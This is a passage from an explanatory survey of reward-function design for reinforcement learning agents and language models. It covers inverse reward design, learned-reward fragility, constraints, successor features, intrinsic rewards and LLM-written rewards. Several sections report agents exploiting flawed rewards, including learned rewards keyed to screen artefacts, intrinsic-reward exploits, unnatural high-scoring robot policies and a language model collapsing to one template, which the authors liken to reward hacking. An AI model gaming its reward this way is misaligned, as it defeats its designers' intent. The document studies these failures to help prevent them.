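In their example, Alice wants software to buy her plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalises only the price, and the software picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 direct flight she wants, and she thinks the job is done. The software never wrongly picked an overnight flight while she was testing, so she forgets to penalise those, and it later buys one.

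Inverse reward design alone cannot determine whether Alice minds overnight flights, because its only evidence is that the $7 flight was best. So the software asks her to compare two deliberately poor rewards that both ignore stops. One would lead it to buy the $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

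The software chooses each question to give as much information as possible about the true reward. It can ask the designer to pick from a small set of rewards or to adjust one or a few weights while the others stay fixed. In simulations with 100 new test environments, even questions with randomly chosen small sets led to better results than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and questions chosen for the information they give did better still.

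Mindermann and colleagues simulated all the answers, however, and told the software exactly how error-prone the simulated designer was. In another test, where the true reward was non-linear, the software could still infer it from questions about linear rewards if its candidates included non-linear ones. When the candidates were all linear, it assigned high probability to a wrong reward. Badly chosen candidates can therefore remove the uncertainty that makes the robot cautious.

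*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on this approach but covers only questions that offer a set of rewards to choose from, because asking people to adjust weights took too much computing.

Questions about one environment still can't determine every weight. On the hard floor, the two most likely pairs of penalties rank the cleaning robot's modes in the same order, so the owner would give the same answers whichever pair was right. Similarly, Alice's answers about dirt and grass can't reveal what she thinks of lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer a weight for a feature missing from the design environment, and suggest choosing new environments to address this.

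### Finding environments that expose a flaw

He and Dragan (2021) developed that remedy in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*. The designer writes a reward for a few environments, and the software infers which true rewards the designer might have meant. It then searches a large collection of other environments for the one that would best narrow these down, and shows it to the designer, who revises the reward. For the cleaning robot, it would propose a carpeted room, because the two most likely pairs of penalties would lead to different behavior there.

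They tested this on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward combined six features. They compared their method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones, on the theory that crowded roads are harder. With simulated designers, their method led to better rewards than either. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. One was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

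He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards over four rounds. They counted violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road, and found that rewards written with their method caused the fewest in new environments. In several of the environments the method proposed, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any rules. These near misses exposed faults that counting or searching for violations would not have found.

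The software can propose only environments that its collection contains or can generate, so it will never show the designer a carpet if nobody has included one. He and Dragan warn that a reward can still fail if the robot ends up somewhere very different from anything in the collection. They also don't guarantee that the software will find every flaw. Each round takes a lot of computation, because the software has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every candidate environment.

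A designer can add a feature later, for instance after first seeing lava. The software then has to reconsider all the earlier rewards with the new feature included, because they no longer count as evidence that the feature's weight is zero.

### Learning the reward from people

Weights are hard to write, so people could instead show the agent what they want. More common methods do this without a written reward, by fitting a neural network to people's comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that keeps the written reward as a starting point. People compare runs by an agent trained on that reward with runs by a trusted reference policy, and the software then corrects the reward only where it was wrongly high.

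Learned rewards can fail because many different rewards fit the data, which is much the same reason written ones can fail. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. They instead froze the finished reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more training, the first agent improved, but new agents trained on the learned reward did worse. They suspect that a skilful first agent produced mostly good runs, so the comparisons contained little information about bad ones. A new agent starts out behaving badly, and the learned reward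 gives it poor guidance. The environment and the true reward hadn't changed, and the true reward was essentially linear, so it was not too complicated to learn.

In a simpler world, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The first agent rarely visited the other room, so the learned reward there was largely guesswork and sometimes far too high. As a result, some new agents earned almost no true reward. Averaging five learned rewards reduced these overestimates, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. Averaging is a promising fix, but the comparisons came from a formula, not people, and longer training of the first agent did not cause the same problem in the simpler worlds. McKinney and colleagues caution that what works in small experiments may not work in large ones.

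Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined what some learned reward functions depended on. One came from a grid where the agent earned a point for reaching a goal block. The agent hid the block when standing on it, and the network had learned to give a point whenever no block was visible. It gave nearly a full point when the researchers removed the block, and almost nothing when the agent reached one of two blocks while the other was still visible. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied on the score display at the edge of the screen.

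Michaud and colleagues had made the task easy by training the networks directly on the true reward, so noisy human feedback did not cause the fault. But a wrong reward does not always lead to bad behaviour. On a grid with two goal blocks, agents trained on the faulty reward did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true one. The fault would be disastrous only in a different environment, such as one with an object that made all the goal blocks disappear, because an agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object.

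### Matching new objects to the user's intent

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses one common cause of such failures, learned rewards that depend on the particular objects in the demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop may want it to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage, but the robot could learn only to avoid laptops.

GIFT has a language model compare the person's demonstrations with other runs in the same scenes, such as those of a planner that takes the shortest path. The model describes in words what the person seems to want, for example "pack art supplies". When the robot meets an unfamiliar object, the model judges whether it is relevant to that aim. If it is, the software treats the object as one from the demonstrations, so modelling clay counts as a paintbrush. Otherwise, it treats the object as a distraction.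 The learned reward is a weighted sum whose weights stay the same.

The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm on four tabletop tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They used more than 50 objects that were absent from training. For each scene, they took 250 pairs of runs and checked whether the adapted reward gave the higher score to the run that matched the person's aim. GIFT beat the next-best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two.

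The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without telling it the aim. Matching by appearance treated a broomstick as similar to a paintbrush, and matching by wording did the same with a toothbrush. Without the aim, the language model often missed relevant objects, so the demonstrations did add something to its general knowledge. In the two tasks tried on a physical robot arm, GIFT's rewards also favoured the right objects, such as the modelling clay for the backpack.

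These tests made perception easy by giving the software the name of each object. The language model, GPT-4o, also varied in how broadly it described the person's aim. A few demonstrations with a paintbrush fit both "pack art supplies", which includes modelling clay, and "set aside painting supplies", which does not. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT does not measure confidence in the description or hold back when confidence is low. A robot using inverse reward design would treat both aims as possible and could ask which one the person meant.

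GIFT also can't correct a wrong trade-off rate. It might help a cleaning robot recognise that an unfamiliar rug needs cleaning like any other floor, but a robot that has learned to penalise each minute too heavily will still leave most of the dirt in the rug.

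## Constraints, limits and weights that can change

The robot's owner may know that a floor is clean enough once 85% of the dirt is gone, even if they don't know how much dirt a minute is worth. The designer can then make removing at least 85% of the dirt a constraint and have the robot save time and energy within it, so nobody has to set a rate between minutes and dirt. On the hard floor, Standard removes 90% and Deep removes 98%. Both meet the constraint, so the robot chooses Standard, which is quicker and uses less energy. On carpet, only Deep reaches 85%, so the robot switches to Deep when it moves house.

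*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) recommends constraints for any requirement that is not negotiable. The paper is about training neural networks in general, but its main point also applies to robots. With a constraint, the designer sets the required level directly instead of setting a trade-off through a weight. The level is in the same units as the thing the owner cares about, so anyone can check whether the robot meets it. Relaxing it is also easier to notice, because lowering the limit from 85% to 75% openly changes what the robot must do, while lowering the weight on dirt looks like routine tuning.

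Constraints can also select options that no set of weights can. The 20-minute clean lost to either the 10-minute or the 40-minute one at every time penalty, but the constraint "Remove as much dirt as possible in 25 minutes" selects it.

### A weight that adjusts itself

With only three modes, the software can discard those that miss the limit. A robot that learns by trial and error has far too many possible policies to list, so engineers often use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the software adjusts as it goes. Suppose the penalties stay at 0.5 per minute and 0.3 per watt-hour, and λ is the weight on each point of dirt. After every clean, the software sets

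new λ = old λ + η × (85 − percentage of dirt removed)

and never lets λ fall below zero. The step size η controls how fast the weight moves. Dirt gains weight after a clean that falls short and loses weight after one that does more than it has to.

Suppose the robot arrives on carpet with λ at 1, the designer's original weight, and η at 0.01. It chooses Quick, falls 45 points short of the limit, and λ rises to 1.45. Deep scores higher than Quick on carpet whenever λ is above 1.11, so the robot switches to Deep. Each Deep clean exceeds the limit by 5 points and lowers λ by 0.05. When λ reaches 1.10, the robot does one Quick clean, which raises λ to 1.55. From then on it does nine Deep cleans for every Quick one, which averages exactly 85%. With smaller steps, λ would stay close to 1.11. On the hard floor, the same rule would bring λ close to 0.4.

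A fixed weight of 1.5 would also have produced Standard on the hard floor and Deep on carpet, but the designer would have needed to know about the carpet to choose it. With a multiplier, the software can reach a suitable weight for each floor, as long as it keeps updating the multiplier. If the designer froze the multiplier at 0.4 after testing in the flat, the robot would choose Quick on carpet again. Ramirez and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

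The occasional Quick clean shows that the multiplier enforces the limit only on average. An owner who wants 85% every time needs a limit on each clean, so the designer has to decide which kind to write.

In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each extra weight requires another training run.

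The multiplier can also fail to settle. On a small problem that no fixed weight could solve, Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates, which adds another setting to tune. With enough damping, the method found the right answer at all eight limits they tried.

### When no mode reaches the limit

Suppose the next house has a rug so thick that even Deep removes only 80% of the dirt. If the software discards every mode below 85%, it has no modes left to choose from. If it uses a multiplier instead, it keeps running Deep, misses the limit by 5 points each time and raises λ by 0.05 after every clean. As λ grows indefinitely, time and energy gradually stop affecting the choice of mode. If the robot had a fourth mode that ran all night to remove 81%, the software would eventually choose it and still miss the limit.

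Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning, because it often means that nothing can satisfy the constraint. The designer can program the software to detect this and alert the owner, but has to decide beforehand what the robot should do until the owner responds.

A limit can also lead to odd choices when the robot can meet it. If one mode removed 84% of the dirt in an hour and another removed 85% in five hours, the robot would choose the slower mode because only that one meets the limit. Few owners would want to wait four more hours for one more percentage point. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty may work better for preferences like this, which have no sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.

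The designer still has to choose the 85% limit and an exchange rate between minutes and watt-hours. The rate made no difference here only because Standard beat Deep on both measures. The limit is also only as reliable as the dirt sensor.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

Another approach keeps the weights but lets the owner change them after training. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives each feature separately instead of one combined number. Designers can train a weight-conditioned policy, which takes the current weights as an input along with the robot's situation. During training, the software varies the weights so the agent learns suitable behaviour for many of them. The owner could have one dial for time and another for energy, and the robot would adjust its behaviour without further training.

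Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar result by storing several policies and scoring them again whenever the weights change. For each policy π, the software learns the feature totals to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. These totals, with later steps discounted, are the policy's successor features, ψ. If the new weights are w, the action's new score is

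Q(s, a) = w1·ψ1(s, a) + w2·ψ2(s, a) + w3·ψ3(s, a)

This is the same sum that gave the scores for the three cleaning modes, but worked out for every state and action. Suppose electricity becomes so expensive that the owner raises the energy penalty on the hard floor from 0.3 to 1.6 per watt-hour. From the stored totals, Quick now scores 49, Standard 48 and Deep −2, so the robot switches to Quick without first cleaning the floor again. Barreto and colleagues give a similar example of a factory whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods vary.

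The robot can combine its stored policies by scoring every action under each of them, in every state, and taking the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored totals are exact, the resulting behaviour is at least as good under the new weights as any stored policy. It can be better, for instance when one policy is best in the kitchen and another in the bedroom. It may still fall short of the best possible policy, because the stored ones may include nothing similar.

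This handles a change in the owner's priorities, as long as the new reward is still a weighted sum of the stored features, a condition that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states. It can't handle a feature that the designer left out. If the software never recorded noise, no choice of weights will make the robot quieter at night.

It also doesn't handle a change in what the robot's actions achieve. Suppose the owner sets the correct penalties, 0.3 and 0.2, but the robot still uses its hard-floor totals in the carpeted house. It then runs Standard, as a robot with a frozen policy would, although Deep is much better on carpet.

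Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, address this by giving the environment its own weights. They describe the effects of actions as a weighted mixture of known patterns, so the software can be given weights for a new floor as well as for new priorities. Their test used a grid of twelve squares with a good exit, a bad exit, a penalty for each step and a chance of slipping sideways. They trained agents on four combinations of step penalty and slipperiness, then tested them on many closely spaced combinations in between. Their method chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method trained on the same four combinations.

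A version trained with different amounts of slipping but only one step penalty still reached 91.3%, while one trained with different penalties but only one amount of slipping reached 86.8%. In this task, varying the dynamics during training helped more than varying the rewards. But the agents received the correct weights for both, and the researchers supplied the features. The guarantee that Nikulski and colleagues prove also weakens as the new dynamics differ more from those in training.

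### How well adjustable agents cope with new surroundings

In *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) ran a larger and harder test. They trained eight multi-objective algorithms on six simulated tasks whose conditions changed after each training run, though they didn't train every algorithm on every task. They then scored each agent in a set of test environments by how much of the best known range of trade-offs it could offer, with a score of 1 meaning the whole range.

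| Task | Best algorithm's score |
|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 0.66 |
| Hopping on one leg | 0.56 |
| Controlling a humanoid | 0.41 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Running on two legs | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros | 0.07 |

An owner could change the reward weights of such an agent and often get behaviour well short of the best for those weights. Teoh and colleagues present these as baseline results, from algorithms not adapted for changing environments.

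Results were more encouraging on the hopping task, whose standard reward is a fixed sum of forward speed, effort and a bonus for staying up. Several of the multi-objective agents scored higher on that sum than an agent trained only to maximise it. Weights that favoured speed made the hopper lean forward and worked best on an ordinary floor. On a slippery floor, the best weights also favoured height, which kept the hopper upright. The single-reward agent had learned one way of moving for all floors and failed in the worst conditions.

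Teoh and colleagues suggest that no single weighted reward may work in every environment, but their result doesn't quite show this, because they measured performance with the same fixed sum on every floor. An agent that recognised the slippery floor could in principle have learned from that sum to stand up straight. The extra weights were useful because they gave the hopper a choice of movements that ordinary training had not produced. The researchers also picked the best-scoring weights after trying many in each environment, which an owner with a new robot could not easily do.

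The designer of an agent with adjustable weights still chooses the features, the range of weights to train on and the default weights. The owner then has to find the right weights, which is the same problem the designer originally faced, although software that infers weights from people's choices could help.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's condition

Some trade-off rates should change from hour to hour. A watt-hour matters little to a robot with a full battery and a great deal to one that may not get back to its dock. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed a theory of animal behaviour around this kind of change. Each internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The animal's drive, D, measures how far it is from its set points, and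 an outcome is rewarding if it reduces the drive:

D = (|h1* − h1|ⁿ + |h2* − h2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

Here h1 is the current level of the first variable and h1* is its set point. If n > m > 1, a hungrier animal gets more reward from the same meal and a larger penalty from the same loss.

Suppose the cleaning robot has a 100 watt-hour battery with a set point of full charge. With n = 4, m = 2 and only one variable, the drive is the square of the missing charge. Multiplying the drive by 0.01 makes it comparable in size to points of dirt. If the robot starts a clean d watt-hours below full and uses k watt-hours, its reward falls by 0.01 × [(d + k)² − d²]. It still earns 1 per point of dirt and loses 0.5 per minute.

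| Charge before the clean | Quick | Standard | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 watt-hours | 70 − 5 − 1 = 64 | 90 − 10 − 4 = 76 | 98 − 20 − 25 = 53 |
| 50 watt-hours | 70 − 5 − 11 = 54 | 90 − 10 − 24 = 56 | 98 − 20 − 75 = 3 |
| 30 watt-hours | 70 − 5 − 15 = 50 | 90 − 10 − 32 = 48 | Not enough charge |

The robot switches from Standard to Quick when it has less than 40 watt-hours left. During a Standard clean, each watt-hour used takes away an average of 0.2 points if the battery starts full and 1.6 points if it starts at 30 watt-hours.

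These scores cover a single clean. When the robot recharges, its drive falls and it earns the lost points back. Over a day that begins and ends with a full battery, the gains and losses cancel, just as they do in potential-based shaping. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting prevents this. With a discount factor γ, the total reward is

D0 − (1 − γ) × (D1 + γD2 + γ²D3 + …)

where D0 is the drive at the start and D1, D2 and so on are the drives after each step. Maximising the total therefore means keeping the drive low, with more emphasis on the near future. A robot that plans beyond the current clean and can recharge soon may give its battery much less importance than the table suggests.

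The formula also shows that a homeostatic reward in effect penalizes the agent on every step it is away from the set points, and a designer can get the size of that penalty wrong. Participant P23's reward in the hunger-and-thirst task was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. Subtracting 1 from each number doesn't change which policy is best over a fixed 200 steps, and it leaves a penalty of 0.5 for hunger, 0.5 for thirst and 1.05 for both. These penalties are almost exactly those of a drive that adds the two needs together. This reward produced an agent that never ate when the food was far away.

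The agent must also observe its own condition. In Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, habits learned in one internal state do not automatically adjust to another, so a robot trained only with a full battery might clean just as thoroughly with a nearly empty one. Misjudging how an outcome will affect that condition causes trouble too. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will nourish them. Similarly, a robot with a faulty gauge could be drawn to a dock that raised the reading without charging the battery.

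In the animal theory, the set points and both exponents are free parameters that evolution might set. A robot's designer must choose them, along with the 0.01 that converts battery drive into points of dirt. The resulting reward responds to the battery's charge, but not to a change of floor or owner.

### Intrinsic reward as a supplement or replacement

A more radical idea is to stop describing the task and reward the agent for things like novelty, learning or control over its surroundings. Belikov makes the case for this in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda published in September 2026. An agent can compute such rewards from its own observations, so designers can use the same reward in any environment. Animals also manage without a hand-written reward function. Bumblebees, for example, roll small balls around with no external reward.

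One such reward is empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment = variety of possible next states − variety that remains once the action is known

An agent in the middle of an empty grid can use its four moves to reliably reach four different squares, which gives it two bits of control. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore prefers places where it has many options and can predict the result of each.

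Belikov also lists ways in which an agent can collect intrinsic rewards without doing anything useful:

| What earns the reward | What the agent may do instead of exploring |
|---|---|
| Control over what happens next | Keep flipping a switch that has many settings |
| Control, with no limit on the size of movements | Make ever larger movements |
| Control over another agent's replies | Exchange arbitrary messages with it |
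| Events it predicted badly | Watch random noise |
| Skills that an observer can tell apart | Wave its arms in easily recognised patterns |

Some of these faults have partial remedies. Rewarding improvement in prediction, instead of prediction error, makes noise less attractive because the agent can't get better at predicting it. Belikov thinks the first problem, which he calls "camping on a toy", probably can't be solved within the agent. He proposes making energy scarce in the environment. As an agent's energy ran low, its movements would become weaker and less predictable, and it would lose control over the toy. It would then have a reason to look for food even though food earned no reward. Belikov describes experiments to test this but has not yet run them.

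Combining several intrinsic rewards could also help, since one may discourage the useless behaviour that another allows. For an agent that draws pictures, Belikov suggests

R = α × control + β × structure + γ × diversity − λ × cost

which is another weighted sum, with four weights for someone to choose. Belikov doesn't propose values for them. He warns that the agent might still produce endless barcodes or repeated textures.

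Adding an intrinsic term to a task reward can help an agent explore, as it did for the agent that searched corridors for worms, but the designer then has to weight the term relative to the task reward. If the intrinsic term replaces the task reward, a cleaning robot has no particular reason to clean. The robot would still return to its dock from time to time because its energy is scarce, but between charges it could go on playing with the light switch.

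## Language models as reward designers and as learners

Someone has to choose the four weights in Belikov's reward function for a drawing agent. A language model can now choose such weights and write the features they multiply. A language model can also be the learner, since developers train language models on weighted sums of quality scores.

### A search that writes its own rewards

Automated reward search is older than today's language models. Singh and colleagues tried thousands of rewards for their hungry and thirsty agent, and later systems evolved small reward programs or tuned the weights on a fixed set of terms. Eureka, a system from 2024, had a language model write the reward as computer code, and many later systems use a similar loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares several of these systems, shows one round in which Eureka had to make a simulated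 robot arm press a button:

1. The language model read a description of the task and wrote eight reward functions.
2. Software trained a separate policy under each of them for a million steps.
3. The software measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best reward led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.
4. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the language model how each of its terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

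This is the same trial and error that human designers use, but with many more trials. The aim is similar to that of Singh and colleagues' optimal reward, but they averaged performance over a range of environments. Here the reward only has to work in one environment, which may include some random variation.

Someone also has to supply a measure of success. Eureka uses the score that comes with the task. Another system, RDA, instead uses a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, to estimate from images how much of the task the robot has completed.

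The benchmark gave six systems the same amount of policy training on four sets of simulated tasks. A system called REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of only the best one, came first on three of the four sets. None of the others consistently beat the rest. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, some from earlier systems and some of their own, and only four clearly helped:

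- keeping the policy from the moment in training when it scored highest on its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by how often the policy completed the task
- letting the language model see four earlier turns of its work

The researchers then improved RDA by changing one choice at a time, and after 24 attempts they had a version that beat it. When they used the task's own score as the ranking signal, the same recipe came first overall on 21 tasks. This modest search over simple choices improved results more than most of the elaborate ideas did.

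Extra rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients. These systems therefore largely automate the weight tuning that people used to do by hand.

### High scores and strange movements

Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained policies and rated whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning the way they expected. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoids, nine scored above 75% on the reward supplied with the task. The raters judged all nine unnatural, as both walking and crawling policies flailed about.

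To check whether the search was at fault for finding odd policies, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained ones. The fault was therefore in the supplied reward, which the search used as its measure of success. If a designer's hand-written score rewards rocking in place, a language model can write reward functions that are very effective at training that behavior.

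Odd movement is sometimes harmless, but in another task, where a robot had to scratch a patient's itch, one policy at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored well on the supplied reward but poorly on the task's separate reward for the patient's preferences.

The two raters, both from the research team, are a very small sample, and they agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But the humanoid result doesn't depend on fine judgments, since 70 of the 73 humanoid naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

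Their ratings also give a reason to be careful with systems that judge by video. The raters' judgments of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. People can't see contact force in a recording, and a vision-language model probably can't either. The researchers had to watch the clips themselves to discover that the model had scored some in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered.

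### When the sum lacks a term

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for reward functions in a task with no convenient score. A language model splits the reward for a racing car into several terms and sets a weight for each. Software then discards rewards that conflict with earlier judgments, using the same Trajectory Alignment Coefficient that helped people tune rewards for Lunar Lander. A vision-language model uses video and driving data to compare, in pairs, the agents trained on the remaining rewards. A person comments on the winner before the next round.

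The resulting agents raced about as well as GT Sophy, which had beaten top human players and was trained with a reward function that experts had refined over a long period. This is strong evidence that automated search can match skilled hand-tuning on a hard task.

The search could also add new terms to the reward, which tuning the weights cannot do. When Muslimani and colleagues had a computer adjust the weight on progress in the same game, the other terms stayed as they were. Tuning is enough if the sum already measures everything that matters. Suppose, however, that the instruction is to win while showing good sportsmanship, and the reward contains only progress and speed. A car that rams a rival off the track may gain on both, so no pair of positive weights expresses the instruction, and the designer has to add a term for contact with other cars.

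Ma and colleagues recount that the first racing agents drove alone, so their designers could simply reward fast laps. Once other cars joined the track, lap time still mattered as much, but rewards had to become more complex to account for the rules of the sport. A search that mainly retunes coefficients would be poorly suited to such a change, and some systems include measures to discourage purely incremental revisions.

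Automated reward design can preserve an old weakness of trial and error, the risk of misjudging a reward function because the agent is only partly trained. Training an agent to GT Sophy's standard takes about ten days, so the study's search evaluated agents after 300 rounds of training and trained only the final one for 1,500. Human designers take the same risk when they watch half-trained agents.

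### Whether the generated rewards transfer

These experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the environment changes. Ma and colleagues ran all of theirs with one car on one track. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers many tasks, but the systems write a new reward for each task, and the paper scores the policy on that same task. The improved recipe also worked on tasks that were not used to develop it. This is good evidence that the recipe generalizes, but it doesn't show whether any particular reward would still work in a changed environment.

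DrEureka, a follow-up to Eureka, aims to move policies from simulation to real robots. It has the language model help choose the training conditions as well as the reward. Varying those conditions can make a policy more robust, but it doesn't show whether the reward's trade-off rates are right.

A direct test would resemble what Fu and colleagues did with inferred rewards. Researchers would run the search in one environment, freeze the winning reward, use it to train a new policy in another environment, and have people judge the behaviour. For the cleaning robot, that would mean generating a reward on the hard floor and using it on carpet. A generated reward has no obvious advantage over a hand-written one here, because the search selects for good behaviour in the design environment and does not distinguish between weights that do equally well there. A language model might choose sensible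 penalties because its training text includes information about carpets, but whether it would do so reliably is an open question.

If automated reward design is easy enough, the robot may not need to transfer its old reward when it moves house. Its software could simulate the new house and search for a new reward, provided it had a trustworthy score for that house. If the score came from the old weights, the search would find a reward that trains the robot, possibly faster than before, to choose Quick on carpet.

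### Language models that learn from weighted rewards

Developers often train a language model by having it answer a question several times, scoring each answer and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a rubric reward, which assigns points to each criterion in a list. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give 5 points for telling the user to seek urgent care and 2 for explaining the likely causes, and subtract 3 for recommending a dose of medicine without asking about allergies. A second language model often checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the sum of their points.

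Other rewards combine a check of the answer with terms for its form, for example:

reward = 1 × (correct) + 0.1 × (right format) − 0.001 × (number of words)

The weights imply trade-off rates here too. The model should write 100 more words only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a user would penalize each word half as much. The table compares a short and a long answer to an easy question and to a hard one. It omits the format term because every answer earns it.

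| Question and answer | Chance of being correct | Score at 0.001 per word | Score at 0.0005 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 100 words | 90% | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Easy, 500 words | 98% | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Hard, 100 words | 10% | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Hard, 500 words | 45% | −0.05 | 0.20 |

Both penalties favour short answers to easy questions, so a developer who tuned the weights on easy questions would see no difference between them. On hard questions, a model trained with the heavier penalty learns to give a quick answer that is nearly always wrong. The cleaning robot chose Quick on carpet because of the same ambiguity.

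### More weight on syntax, worse syntax

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when designers change the weights in a reward of this kind. Their models had to turn a written description of a business process, such as handling an order, into a diagram in a standard notation. Software scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities. Syntax measures how well it obeys the notation's rules, readability measures how simple it is to follow, and faithfulness measures how closely it matches a reference diagram. (The paper's names for the last two are pragmatic and semantic quality.) The reward was

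R = w1·syntax + w2·readability + w3·faithfulness, if the diagram is valid

R = p, if it is not

with weights that sum to 1 and p set to either −1 or 0. The three scores average 16, 15 and 7 separate measurements, so even "equal" weights give a single faithfulness measurement more than twice the influence of a single syntax rule.

They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The table gives the results for Llama, which had first learned to imitate example diagrams. The scores cover only the valid diagrams among 105 attempts.

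| Weights in the reward | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

When the weight on syntax rose from a third to 60%, the syntax score fell from 0.926 to 0.662. Each of the other two qualities also scored lower with 60% of the weight than when all three were weighted equally.

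Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the training method compares four diagrams for each description by how far each one's reward is from the group's average. If the four hardly differ in syntax, a reward dominated by syntax may give the model little useful guidance. Second, all three qualities belong to the same diagram, so optimizing for one can damage the structure the others depend on.

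The explanation about guidance needs a qualification, because the method also divides by the spread of the rewards within the group. If four diagrams had the same syntax score, that division would cancel the change in weights and leave the model's guidance practically unchanged. The extra weight can do harm only when syntax scores vary a little, because those small differences count three times as much relative to the other two qualities.

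The syntax-heavy reward scored the better behaviour higher, but training failed to find it. Under that reward's formula, valid diagrams from the equal-weight model average 0.86, while those from the model trained on the syntax-heavy reward average 0.68. This problem differs from a wrong trade-off rate and resembles Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward worked with one learning algorithm but not another.

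Chance may also explain much of it. Rombach and colleagues wrote two programs for the equal-weight reward, which should have behaved identically, but Llama scored 0.926 on syntax with one and 0.869 with the other. Without the imitation stage, it scored 0.664 and 0.839 with those programs and 0.769 with the syntax-heavy reward. Equal weights had therefore produced almost the same collapse as the syntax-heavy ones. The researchers trained each configuration once, and their significance tests compare the outputs of finished models, so the tests cannot show whether a second training run would have gone the same way.

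Extra weight on syntax barely changed Qwen's syntax score, which was 0.881 against 0.888 with equal weights. Putting 60% of the weight on readability raised readability from 0.923 to 0.946 but lowered syntax to 0.812. Putting 60% on faithfulness lowered faithfulness slightly and raised readability to 0.962. Rombach and colleagues suggest that readability improves most easily because a model can always draw a simpler diagram, whereas faithfulness depends on a reference diagram that the model is not given. Like the experiments in *GDPO*, these results suggest that a model may improve whatever is easiest to improve, regardless of which quality has the largest weight.

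The value of p mattered for Qwen too. When an invalid diagram scored 0 instead of −1, Qwen settled on one simple template and used it for nearly every description. Its syntax score stayed at 0.750 with almost no variation, and its readability score rose to 0.964. Rombach and colleagues compare this to reward hacking and blame the design of the reward. But the template was not the best behaviour even under the reward that produced it. With invalid diagrams scored as 0, the template model averages about 0.75 on the test descriptions, while the model trained with the penalty averages about 0.76. The penalty may have helped by making it risky to rely on a single structure during training.

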